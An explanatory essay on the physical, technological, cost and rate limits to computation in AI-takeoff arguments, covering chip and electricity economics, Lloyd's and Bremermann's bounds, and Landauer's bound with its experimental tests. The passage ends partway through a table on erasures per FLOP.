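# Physical limits and cost limits in arguments about how far and how fast AI can advance

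## Two kinds of ceiling and how to tell them apart

Developers measure the computation that AI systems use in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training a leading language model now takes around 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). If every person on Earth did one per second, training would take about 400 million years. More computation has so far tended to produce more capable models, so AI forecasts depend heavily on how much more of it the world can supply. This supply matters most in arguments about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Forecasts of a fast takeoff assume that enough computation will be available, and a common objection is that AI will hit a limit.

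That reply can mean at least four things: the laws of physics allow no more computation, silicon chips cannot be improved further, nobody will pay for the next step, or power lines and buildings cannot go up fast enough. People easily shift from one meaning to another, but the four have very different consequences for how far AI can go and how soon.

### What "limit" can mean

A physical ceiling is a limit that the laws of nature place on computation, whatever machine is built and whatever its price. The speed of light is a similar ceiling on air travel, but it is so far above the speed of any aircraft that airlines have never had to plan around it. The best-known example in computing is Landauer's bound, the minimum heat a computer must release when it erases one bit of information.

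A technology ceiling is the best that one way of building something can reach. Propellers lose efficiency as the tips of their blades near the speed of sound, and jet engines got aircraft past that limit. Nearly every computer chip on sale uses a silicon-transistor design called CMOS, which has a ceiling of its own. In *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate a 50% chance that progress will stop before CMOS chips become about 200 times as energy-efficient as the H100, the AI chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Although their estimate is based on physics (wires, voltages, the energy needed to switch a transistor), it applies only to computers built with CMOS.

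A cost ceiling is the most computation that someone can or will pay for at current prices. Concorde carried passengers faster than sound until 2003, when its airlines withdrew it because it was no longer profitable. In AI, a handful of very large firms pay for the computation. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. A firm that spends more than its operating cash flow has to draw on savings, borrow or find investors. The ceiling is soft because firms can use this money to keep spending, and in August Epoch AI judged from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

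The remaining kind is a rate limit, which caps how fast something can grow but not how large it can become. A new runway takes years, and an airport can't halve that time by paying twice as much. Some projects have both a cost limit and a rate limit. According to figures in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's Stargate Abilene data centre in Texas needs 32 billion dollars and around two years of construction. A richer buyer could raise the money more easily but would still have to wait most of the two years.

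The most important distinction is between physical ceilings, which are fixed, and cost ceilings, which move. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, a cost ceiling set at the largest training budget of 2016 would have been too low by a factor of more than 400 by 2023.

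Headroom is the ratio of a ceiling to the present value of whatever it caps. Large ratios are easier to handle in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, so the 200-fold headroom of CMOS chips is about 2.3 OOMs. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. A developer who finds a way to train the same model with a third of the operations has tripled its effective compute with the same hardware. Physical ceilings apply to the operations that hardware carries out, so they don't directly cap effective compute, let alone what a system can do.

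### How a physical limit turns into a cost

Physics can matter to a buyer long before anyone reaches a physical ceiling, because it sets a minimum for one part of the price. The cost of an operation has two main parts:

cost per FLOP = (hardware cost ÷ lifetime FLOP) + (electricity price ÷ FLOP per joule)

The hardware term is the purchase price of a chip divided by the number of operations it will perform before its owner retires it. The electricity term is the price of a joule divided by the number of operations the chip performs per joule. A limit on energy efficiency, whether it comes from Landauer's bound or from CMOS, caps FLOP per joule, so it sets a minimum only for the electricity term.

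How much this floor matters depends on electricity's share of the total cost. For an H100, Epoch AI uses a 2025 price of 26,000 dollars, excluding the server, and Nvidia's datasheet gives a maximum power of 700 watts. If the chip runs at maximum power for four years and electricity costs 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, it uses about 24,500 kilowatt-hours. That electricity costs just under 1,500 dollars, or about 5 percent of the combined cost of the chip and its electricity.

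At its peak speed for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, about 990 trillion operations a second, the chip performs roughly 1.25 × 10²³ operations in the four years, so each operation (FLOP) costs 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ dollars in hardware and 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ dollars in electricity. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore use about 21 million dollars' worth of chips and 1.2 million dollars' worth of power. Real runs cost more because they fall short of peak speed, but both figures rise by the same proportion as long as the chip keeps drawing full power.

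The result is similar for newer chips. Epoch AI estimates that the GB300, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, sells for 38,000 to 49,000 dollars, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists the chip at 1,400 watts. A whole cluster is a better test because it includes servers, cables and cooling. The largest AI supercomputer in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that it had 200,000 chips, hardware worth 7 billion dollars and a power requirement of 300 megawatts.

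| | Hardware price (dollars) | Power | Four years of electricity at 6 cents (dollars) | Electricity's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chip | 26,000 | 700 W | 1,500 | 5% |
| GB300 chip | 38,000–49,000 | 1,400 W | 2,900 | 6–7% |
| Colossus, March 2025 | 7 billion | 300 MW | 630 million | 8% |

The single-chip rows leave out the power used by the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre at peak operation draws 2.44 times as much power as its chips alone. That would raise the H100's electricity bill to about 3,600 dollars. But servers and networks also add to the purchase price. Cottier and colleagues multiply the price of a bare chip by 1.64 to include the server and by a further 1.23 to include the rest of the cluster. This roughly doubles the price, so electricity again comes to around 6 percent.

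Other methods give similar results. Epoch AI has modelled a typical one-gigawatt American data centre that costs 8.5 billion dollars a year to own and run. Its inputs, including a higher electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, imply an annual electricity bill of roughly 590 million dollars, or 7 percent of the total. In the training runs that Cottier and colleagues studied, energy averaged 9 percent of the combined cost of hardware and energy. For four models, they also counted the cost of experiments and research staff, and energy's share was 2 to 6 percent.

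Free electricity would therefore cut an AI developer's computing bill by roughly 5 to 10 percent. A chip at the CMOS limit of energy efficiency would save a similar share if its price and speed stayed the same. Its four-year power bill would be about $7 instead of $1,500, which would lower the cost per FLOP by 5 percent. Electricity would have to cost more than a dollar per kilowatt-hour, about 18 times the price assumed here, before four years of power for an H100 cost more than the chip itself.

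Efficiency also affects the hardware term, because a chip can shed only so much heat. If a new design does twice as many operations per joule, it can do twice as many within the same 700 watts, which spreads the purchase price over twice the work. If efficiency stopped improving, the lost savings on hardware would probably be larger than the lost savings on power. But a bound on FLOP per joule doesn't determine a chip's price, which depends on factories, competition and profit margins. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to produce, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced a price of $30,000 to $40,000.

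If the gap between those figures closed and a B200 sold at its production cost, electricity would make up a much larger share of its lifetime cost, about 28 percent at 1,200 watts on the same terms as before. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, forecast that "the cost of intelligence should eventually converge to near the cost of electricity" as the production of data centres becomes automated. In the formula, the hardware term would shrink towards zero, leaving the electricity term, which has a physical floor. The forecast is coherent, but at 2025 prices the hardware term was still more than ten times the electricity term.

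The formula also counts only the share of the chips' working life that a training run uses, not the full price of buying them. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost about 40 million dollars to train by this kind of accounting, but the hardware it ran on cost 800 million to acquire. Somebody had to provide the 800 million first, so the larger number sets the cost ceiling on who can afford to build at all.

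### Scarce power and cheap power

Electricity is a small share of the bill, but it can still limit AI, because a resource that is cheap per unit may be unavailable this year. Huang has called AI a power-limited industry, and American developers constantly complain about the grid. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* argues that data centres expand at the pace of product development, while power systems expand at the slower pace of infrastructure and regulation. Cottier and colleagues, whose own figures for energy costs are low, similarly warn that regulatory and logistical hurdles may still cause bottlenecks.

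So the American power shortage is a rate limit, and a comparison with China supports this reading. Fortune (2025) reported on a tour of China's AI centres by Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, who found that people there regarded energy supply as a "solved problem". The laws of physics are the same in both countries, but the speed at which each can bring new power to a site differs. Money can increase that speed to some extent. Ostrovsky argues that operators who can pay for chips can probably pay for power too, and gives the example of xAI, which used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days.

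China has easier access to power, but its computation is not cheaper than America's. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* examined the common view that America has better chips and China has cheaper electricity, and concluded that the United States can build much more cost-efficient data centres. This is to be expected, since electricity accounts for 5 to 10 percent of the cost and chips for most of the rest.

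### Questions to put to any limit

Four questions bring out which kind of limit an argument rests on and how much weight it can bear:

1. What quantity does the limit cap?
2. How much headroom remains between the cap and present practice?
3. Which assumptions does the estimate need?
4. What would it cost to get near the cap?

The CMOS estimate shows why all four are necessary. Ho and colleagues estimate that energy efficiency can reach at most about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule for 16-bit arithmetic, which gives the factor of 200 in headroom. They also estimate that, at this limit, a year-long training run using as much energy as the whole world did in 2021 could perform around 10³⁵ FLOP, some ten billion times the computation behind GPT-4. The same ceiling therefore leaves a headroom of 200 when measured in operations per joule and ten billion when measured in operations per year, so a writer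 who omits the unit can make the limit look close or remote by choosing which number to quote.

The estimate also assumes that developers stay with CMOS, and it depends on the precision of the arithmetic. The central figure is about 17 times higher for 4-bit numbers, which take much less energy to process, than for 16-bit numbers. Even at 16 bits, the uncertainty is wide.

The energy alone would cost about 8 trillion dollars at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. At the H100's price of 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ dollars per FLOP, 10³⁵ operations would also use up some 20 quadrillion dollars' worth of chips, well over a hundred times the world's annual economic output. A trillion dollars of hardware at that price would perform about 5 × 10³⁰ operations, roughly 1/20,000 of the ceiling.

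## Lloyd's one-kilogram computer: the outermost physical limits

The CMOS ceiling holds only until somebody finds a better way to build computers. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd looked for limits that no invention could get around. He imagined a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, about the size of a laptop. Assuming nothing about how the machine works, he calculated the most it could do from a few constants of nature, such as the speed of light and Planck's constant. His "ultimate laptop" could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ logical operations per second on about 10³¹ bits of memory. A logical operation is a basic step such as NOT, which turns a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0.

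### Speed from energy

A logical operation moves the computer from one physical state to another, and the two must differ enough for a measurement to tell them apart with certainty. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for this change. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), proved that a system with average energy E, counted from the lowest energy it can have, needs at least

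t = πħ ÷ 2E

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Twice the energy allows a change in half the time.

In the proof, a quantum state is a combination of components, each with a definite energy and oscillating at a frequency proportional to that energy. The components start in step, and the state becomes fully distinguishable from its starting point once they have drifted far enough out of step that its overlap with the starting state is zero. If component n has energy Eₙ and makes up a share pₙ of the state, the overlap after time t is the sum of pₙ × exp(−iEₙt/ħ). Margolus and Levitin used the inequality cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x), which holds for all x ≥ 0, to show that this sum cannot reach zero before t = πħ/2E. For an equal combination of two states with energies 0 and 2E, the overlap reaches zero at exactly that time, so no tighter bound is possible.

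Earlier results based the limit on how fast a system can change on the spread of its energies. A system with a modest average energy can have an enormous spread, so those results left open the possibility that it could change arbitrarily fast. The theorem ruled this out by basing the limit on the average energy.

Lloyd then put in the largest energy a kilogram can have, which is mc², or 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules:

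operations per second = 2E ÷ πħ = 5.4 × 10⁵⁰

This treats the machine's whole mass as energy available for computing. In a real laptop, almost all of that energy remains in the mass of its particles and does no computing. Margolus and Levitin also showed that a system passing through a long series of different states can run only half as fast as one that alternates between two, but a factor of two hardly matters at this scale.

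Adding more gates, the parts of a computer that carry out logical operations, would not raise the total number of operations per second. If a million gates share the energy equally, each gets a millionth of it and takes a million times as long per operation, so together they perform as many operations per second as one gate with all the energy. Today's chips gain speed from extra cores only because they are far below this limit.

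### Memory from entropy

A system that can be in N distinguishable states can store log₂N bits. Entropy is a measure of the number of states, so Lloyd needed the highest entropy that a kilogram in a litre could have. He estimated it by supposing that all the matter turns into light. A litre of light with 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules of energy has a temperature of 5.9 × 10⁸ kelvin and enough entropy for 2.1 × 10³¹ bits. Other kinds of particle would add to this, but not by much, since ten thousand times as many kinds would raise the answer only tenfold.

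With all its memory in use, the machine could flip each bit about 10¹⁹ times a second. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross the ten-centimetre box, and in that time each bit flips about ten billion times. The two sides of the computer would therefore have to work almost independently, so the machine would best suit problems that split into many separate parts.

A calculation in which each step depends on the last would run better on a smaller machine, and the smallest possible one is a black hole. A one-kilogram black hole has a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres. Its energy is the same, so its speed limit is still 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, but it can hold only 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits. A signal can travel around it in about the time a bit takes to flip, so the computation is fully serial.

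The memory figure follows from the Bekenstein bound, which the physicist Jacob Bekenstein published in 1981. It caps the entropy of anything with energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on the physics and economics of AI, gives it as

S ≤ 2πkER ÷ ħc

where k is Boltzmann's constant and c the speed of light. For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, this works out at about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits, far more than Lloyd's litre of light can hold. At the radius of the black hole it comes to 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, and the black hole reaches it exactly.

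Lloyd estimated that the black hole would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, after at most 10³² operations. Physicists would need a theory of quantum gravity, which they don't yet have, to know whether anyone could program it or read the answer from its radiation. Lloyd has since become more doubtful. In *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, Reilly and Lloyd (2025) point out that a black hole performs far more operations in its lifetime than it has bits to record errors. By their formula, a one-kilogram black hole could tolerate roughly one error in 10¹⁵ operations, and they conclude that correcting errors in even very small black holes looks physically intractable.

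### Heat, errors and control

Lloyd did not expect anyone to build the one-litre version either. Its memory would be almost 40 times as hot as the centre of the Sun, and he compared it to a thermonuclear explosion. The designer would also need exact control over everything inside. Lloyd noted that some small quantum computers already flip bits as fast as the theorem allows for the energy they use, but they use very little energy. Physicists keep such machines cold to control them.

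The computer must also correct its errors, which means erasing the wrong bits, and by Landauer's bound every erasure releases heat. Even at 590 million kelvin, the laptop's surface can radiate heat only at a limited rate. Lloyd calculated that the laptop would overheat unless fewer than one operation in ten billion went wrong. At that error rate it would still radiate 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun, and would need energy supplied just as fast, an amount equal to its entire mass-energy every fifth of a nanosecond. Lloyd concluded that a real machine would have to run below the maximum speed that physics permits.

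### A computer made of ordinary matter

Lloyd also gave a lower figure for a computer that remains solid. A kilogram of ordinary matter contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each nucleus stored one bit, and the electrical forces between nuclei and electrons switched the bits, each bit could change about 10¹⁵ times a second, for a total of about 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

This machine would be hard to use, though it would not explode when switched on. Lloyd noted that a connection carrying 10¹² bits per second would need thousands of years to read and rewrite even 10²³ bits of memory. Heat would be a problem here too. If every operation erased one bit at room temperature, 10⁴⁰ operations per second would release at least 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than a hundred times the sunlight that reaches Earth. If only one operation in ten billion erased a bit, the kilogram would still give off 3 gigawatts,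 about as much as three large nuclear reactors generate. So 10⁴⁰ operations per second is still an upper limit and a poor guide to what a working device could do.

Present chips are far below both figures. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, and dividing Lloyd's numbers by that rate suggests headroom of almost 36 OOMs for the ultimate laptop and 25 for ordinary matter. Newer chips are faster at lower precision, with the hardware site Wccftech listing 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for Nvidia's Blackwell at 8 bits and Nvidia giving 1.5 × 10¹⁶ for Blackwell Ultra at 4 bits.

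But a logical operation is much smaller than a FLOP. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes very roughly a thousand logical operations, so the H100 performs about 10¹⁸ logical operations per second, which lowers the headroom to about 33 and 22 OOMs. This conversion is crude, but even if it were off by a factor of 100, at least 20 OOMs would remain.

At the milder limit, one kilogram could do the arithmetic of a 10²⁶-FLOP training run in about ten trillionths of a second. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI figures updated in November 2026. At peak speed, it would need about 19 hours for the same run.

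### Other bounds on a kilogram

Hans-Joachim Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in 1962 of mc²/h, or 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for one kilogram, exactly a quarter of Lloyd's figure. Lloyd reports criticism that Bremermann misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time, and the review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) describes his treatment as "largely disputed".

*Modified Planck units* (2017) raises a different objection. At Bremermann's limit, a kilogram would complete an operation every 10⁻⁵⁰ seconds, which is shorter than the Planck time of 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, the scale at which current theories of space and time stop working. The limit also ignores the processor's size, and therefore the time signals need to cross it. This is a good objection to a single gate running at that speed, but it has less force against Lloyd's laptop, which spreads the operations over 10³¹ bits,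 each taking about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ seconds to flip.

Gravity may lower the limit somewhat. Gambini, Porto and Pullin (2005), in *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, point out that ordinary quantum mechanics assumes a perfect clock. A more accurate clock needs more mass, and too much mass in a small space collapses into a black hole, so even the best possible clock is slightly inaccurate. This inaccuracy causes computing errors, which increase with the energy per gate, and the computer can't send errors out for correction faster than light. They conclude that a one-kilogram machine could perform at most 10⁴⁷ operations per second in parallel and 10⁴² in series. The argument relies on ideas about quantum gravity that no experiment has confirmed. The correction barely affects the ordinary-matter computer, which could still reach 10⁴⁰ operations per second in parallel.

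| Limit for one kilogram | Operations per second | Headroom above an H100, at 1,000 logical operations per FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Lloyd, all mass used as energy | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 33 OOMs |
| Bremermann | 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 32 OOMs |
| Gambini and colleagues, parallel | 10⁴⁷ | 29 OOMs |
| Gambini and colleagues, serial | 10⁴² | 24 OOMs |
| Lloyd, ordinary matter | 10⁴⁰ | 22 OOMs |

Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, raises a more basic challenge to Lloyd's calculation, which assumes that each logical operation requires a complete change to a distinguishable state. Jordan designed a quantum system that avoids this requirement. It combines many successive steps of a program in a broad wave that moves from the program's beginning to its end. Each small movement advances the computation but leaves the overall state almost unchanged. The system passes through only about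 three fully distinguishable states, however long the program is, so its speed relative to its energy has no upper limit.

Jordan argues that energy alone can't limit computing speed. He doesn't think the universe allows unlimited speed, and whether such a system could survive noise is an open question, but he argues that any limit needs a further assumption, such as a maximum density of bits together with a maximum signal speed. Both are easy to estimate for ordinary matter. With 10²⁵ nuclei in a litre, neighbours are about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres apart, and light covers that distance in 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ seconds. If no nucleus can take part in more than one operation in that time, the total is at most about 10⁴³ operations per second, whatever the energy. Jordan's objection therefore undermines the derivation of the 10⁵⁰ figure but still leaves a limit within about three orders of magnitude of Lloyd's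 milder one.

### The whole universe

These limits all apply to one kilogram, and a richer civilisation can use more. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd extended the calculation to everything within the distance light has had time to travel since the Big Bang. He multiplied the energy of all that matter by the age of the universe and divided by ħ. The universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations so far, on 10⁹⁰ bits, or 10¹²⁰ bits if gravity can store information too.

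Lloyd estimated that all the computing people had done by about 2001 came to no more than roughly 2 × 10³¹ operations, a deliberately high figure. Colossus 2 could match it in about five months at peak speed, again assuming a thousand logical operations per FLOP.

The accelerating expansion of the universe also limits future computation, because it carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Krauss and Starkman calculated in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004) that a civilisation could collect at most 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules if it sent out machines at close to the speed of light to turn matter into radiation and beam it home. The expansion also gives empty space a slight temperature, below which a computer can't cool itself without using extra energy, and this sets a minimum energy for each bit. Dividing the total energy by this minimum gives 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits for all future computation.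 They concluded that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power every 18 months to two years, could not continue for more than 600 years.

### The four questions

Lloyd's main bound caps the logical operations per second that a given amount of energy can perform, and his second caps the bits that a given volume can hold. Neither caps the total for an industry that can build more machines, and only the figures for the universe do.

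All the estimates above leave at least 20 orders of magnitude of headroom per kilogram. Lloyd calculated in 2000 that computers would take 250 years to reach his limit in the unlikely event that Moore's law continued. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites this figure alongside Krauss and Starkman's 600 years. It concludes that such distant limits should not meaningfully affect when AI matches the top one percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

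The bounds do exclude endless growth. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) includes a Bremermann-type cap in its model of self-improving AI, so computing speed can never exceed a fixed multiple of the system's energy. In some other models, progress becomes infinite at a finite date, but Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally and lists several ceilings that could apply much earlier, including the limits of silicon. Even steady exponential growth uses up headroom quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, 20 orders of magnitude of headroom would last 29 years, and Lloyd's limits would not stop the growth before then.

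The size of the gap is also not evidence against present methods. Reilly and Lloyd argue that because current AI is inefficient compared with the brain, the path to general intelligence lies in new kinds of computer rather than in scaling current designs. The inefficiency shows that better computers are possible, but not that the existing kind will stop improving or fall short of general intelligence.

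The bounds assume that quantum mechanics is correct and, given Jordan's result, that there is some limit on how densely bits can be packed or how strongly they can interact. Getting anywhere near these bounds would also require nearly perfect control of every particle, very few errors, and a way to remove the heat.

Nobody can say what that would cost, because nobody knows how to do it and the equations don't include prices. But matching the milder limit, one kilogram of Lloyd's ordinary matter, would take about 10²² H100s. At 26,000 dollars each, they would cost 2.6 × 10²⁶ dollars, or about two trillion years of the world's economic output. A trillion dollars would buy 38 million H100s, which would fall 14 orders of magnitude short.

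## Landauer's bound and the efficiency left in ordinary chips

Heat stops a computer long before Lloyd's speed limits do. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, proposed his bound on the heat of erasure in 1961:

heat per erased bit ≥ kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.693. At room temperature (300 kelvin), erasing one bit takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. The bound limits energy efficiency, but not how fast a computer runs or how many computers people build.

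### Why erasing a bit releases heat

A memory that is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1 has two possible states, so its entropy is k ln 2. A reset puts it in state 0 whatever it held before, which leaves one possible state and an entropy of zero. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least the k ln 2 that the memory lost. Heat flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by the amount of heat divided by T, so the reset must release at least kT ln 2 of heat.

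The bound applies to the reset because the original value can't be recovered from the result. Many ordinary logic operations lose information in the same way. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. A NOT gate loses no information, so the bound doesn't apply to it. Reversible computing would escape the bound by using only steps that can be undone.

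Cooling the computer lowers T but saves no energy overall. A refrigerator has to move the heat out to room-temperature surroundings, and even an ideal one uses enough energy to bring the total back to the room-temperature figure.

A machine can also avoid erasure by writing every result to blank memory. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) shows that the heat released inside such a machine can be arbitrarily small. But Landauer's bound applies again once we count the work of preparing the blank memory, or once the machine has to reuse its memory.

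### Testing the bound with a single particle

Nobody tested Landauer's argument for half a century, because 10⁻²¹ joules is too little heat to measure directly. A group in Lyon published the first test in 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes it in full. The group used a laser to hold a glass bead, two thousandths of a millimetre across, in water. The laser jumped between two points 10,000 times a second, and the points acted on the bead like two wells with a barrier between them. The bead stood for 0 when it was in the left well and 1 when it was in the right.

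To erase the bit, the physicists dimmed the laser, which lowered the barrier. They then moved the water past the laser, dragging the bead towards the left well with steadily growing force, before raising the barrier again. They used the same procedure whether the bead started on the left or the right. A camera recorded the bead's position about 500 times a second, and they calculated the heat from its path and the known drag force.

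They repeated each version of the procedure a few hundred times. The average heat fell as they erased more slowly, and a curve fitted to the results levelled off at 0.72 kT, close to the predicted 0.693 kT. The bound applies only to the average. Some individual runs released less heat than the bound, and a few even absorbed heat, because random collisions with water molecules sometimes helped move the bead the right way.

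The erasure failed in at least 5 percent of runs, leaving the bead in the wrong well once the barrier was back up, and the physicists averaged the heat only over the successful runs. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, avoided this problem with a higher barrier, which they created by tracking a particle with a camera and steering it with electric fields.

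They also ran a control. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier, tilted the wells towards one side and raised the barrier again. In the control they left out the tilt, so the particle could end up on either side and no information was lost. Extrapolating to very slow operation, they found that erasing took 0.71 kT of energy and the control 0.05 kT, each with an uncertainty of 0.03 kT. Some physicists and philosophers had doubted Landauer's argument. The control is stronger evidence for it than the size of the heat alone, because the energy needed nearly vanished when the same equipment made similar movements without erasing anything.

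### Speed and reliability cost extra

In both experiments, the heat reached the bound only when extrapolated to infinitely slow erasure. For the Lyon bead, the heat above the bound was about 8 kT divided by the duration in seconds, so a 40-second erasure released 0.2 kT more than the bound and a 5-second erasure released 1.6 kT more.

Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, proved that some such penalty is unavoidable for systems of this kind. The least possible work for a complete erasure in time τ lies between

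kT × (ln 2 + Var ÷ 2Dτ) and kT × (ln 2 + 2 Var ÷ Dτ)

where Var measures how widely the particle's position is spread at the start and D is how quickly it diffuses. Halving the time doubles the extra term. The Lyon experiment had spent nearly six times the minimum extra work and Jun's about three times, so better control would have helped, but only up to a point. The bead's figures don't carry over to transistors, since electrons cover much shorter distances far more quickly.

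Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-erasure energy-cost lower bound and its first-order correction under restricted control*, calculated the minimum energy for erasure when an experimenter can adjust the wells in only a few simple ways. For very fast erasure, this minimum is again inversely proportional to the erasure time, and it also depends on the required chance of success.

A related result concerns thermodynamic computers, experimental machines that let a noisy physical system settle into a state that encodes the answer. The machine spends part of its time driving the system towards that state and the rest measuring it, and a longer measurement gives a more accurate answer. Rolandi, Abiuso and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing*, score the quality of the answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means the smallest error that the total time allows.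 They prove that

wasted energy × total time × (1 − quality) ≥ a constant

The constant depends on the temperature, the friction in the system and how far the computation has to move the system. If the total time stays the same, raising the quality from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the minimum waste by five. The proof doesn't cover the digital logic in AI chips, where reliability takes energy for a simpler reason.

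A digital bit needs an energy barrier high enough that random heat won't flip it, and the chance of a flip falls exponentially with the barrier's height. In the Lyon experiment, the bead jumped between wells about every 10 seconds when the barrier was 2.2 kT and about every 3,000 seconds when it was 8 kT. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, the chip makes 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switches a second. If the chance of a thermal error per switch is exp(−E/kT), where E is the barrier height, keeping errors below one a year would take a barrier of about 60 kT, roughly 90 times Landauer's bound. An ordinary transistor turns nearly all of that energy into heat each time it switches.

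In principle a designer could recover the energy by switching slowly, but standard memory circuits make this difficult. Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025), in *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, measured erasure in a silicon cell of the kind used in DRAM, the main working memory of computers. A DRAM cell stores a bit as charge on a capacitor, and theirs was so small that they could count single electrons. Even with effectively unlimited time for each erasure, the cell never reached the bound.

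The bead had two wells, one for each value of the bit, but the capacitor has only one, so at least one of its two charge levels is always out of balance with its surroundings. When the erasure begins, the charge runs back towards the bottom of the well and its energy escapes as heat, however slowly the erasure is done. Reducing the cell's error rate requires setting the two levels further apart, which releases more heat. By their formulas, a cell that fails once in 600 erasures releases about 6 times Landauer's bound, and one that fails once in 10¹⁵ releases about 45 times. They expect the same constraint in most electronics, which also consist of transistors and capacitors.

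Chen and Limmer (2026), in *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory*, found a similar minimum when they simulated DRAM. Even with the best control they could find, and at only 78 millivolts, slow erasure released about 30 times as much heat as Landauer's bound requires. They also simulated SRAM, the faster memory inside processors, which leaks current for as long as it holds a bit. Erasing it too slowly therefore wastes energy, and an intermediate speed uses the least.

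### From erasures to AI operations

Landauer's bound sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, so using it to forecast AI progress requires an estimate of how many bits are erased per FLOP. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note on how far AI could go by improving its own software and hardware, uses about 10. An 8-bit operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one, which erases 8 bits, and the estimate includes a little more for intermediate steps. This gives a ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. The note estimates that present chips achieve 10¹³ FLOP per joule, which leaves room for about 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement.

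The estimate's weak point is that it allows for too little information loss in intermediate steps. A circuit that multiplies even two 4-bit numbers contains 16 AND gates and 12 small adders, and most of them discard information. To lose only about 10 bits over a whole 8-bit operation, a chip would have to carry out nearly all of its inner steps reversibly. The figure therefore describes a mostly reversible chip that discards its inputs at the end, although Forethought presents it as a limit for non-reversible computing.

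In their study of CMOS, Ho and colleagues use a different count, estimating that a highly optimised chip would switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors per 4-bit operation. Each switch overwrites the transistor's previous state, so it is roughly one erasure. At 3,000 erasures per FLOP, the ceiling falls to 10¹⁷ FLOP per joule and the headroom to 4 OOMs. An 8-bit multiplier needs about four times as many transistors as a 4-bit one, which would reduce the headroom by another 0.6 OOMs.

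A calculation in the LessWrong thread *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs* assumes a higher number, about a million erasures per FLOP. For a PlayStation 5, this left three or four orders of magnitude of possible efficiency gains. The same assumption would leave only 1.5 orders of magnitude for Forethought's present-day chip.

| Erasures per FLOP | Maximum FLOP per joule | Headroom above 10¹³ | Electricity for a 10²⁶-FLOP training run at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour |
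|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 OOMs | 6 cents |
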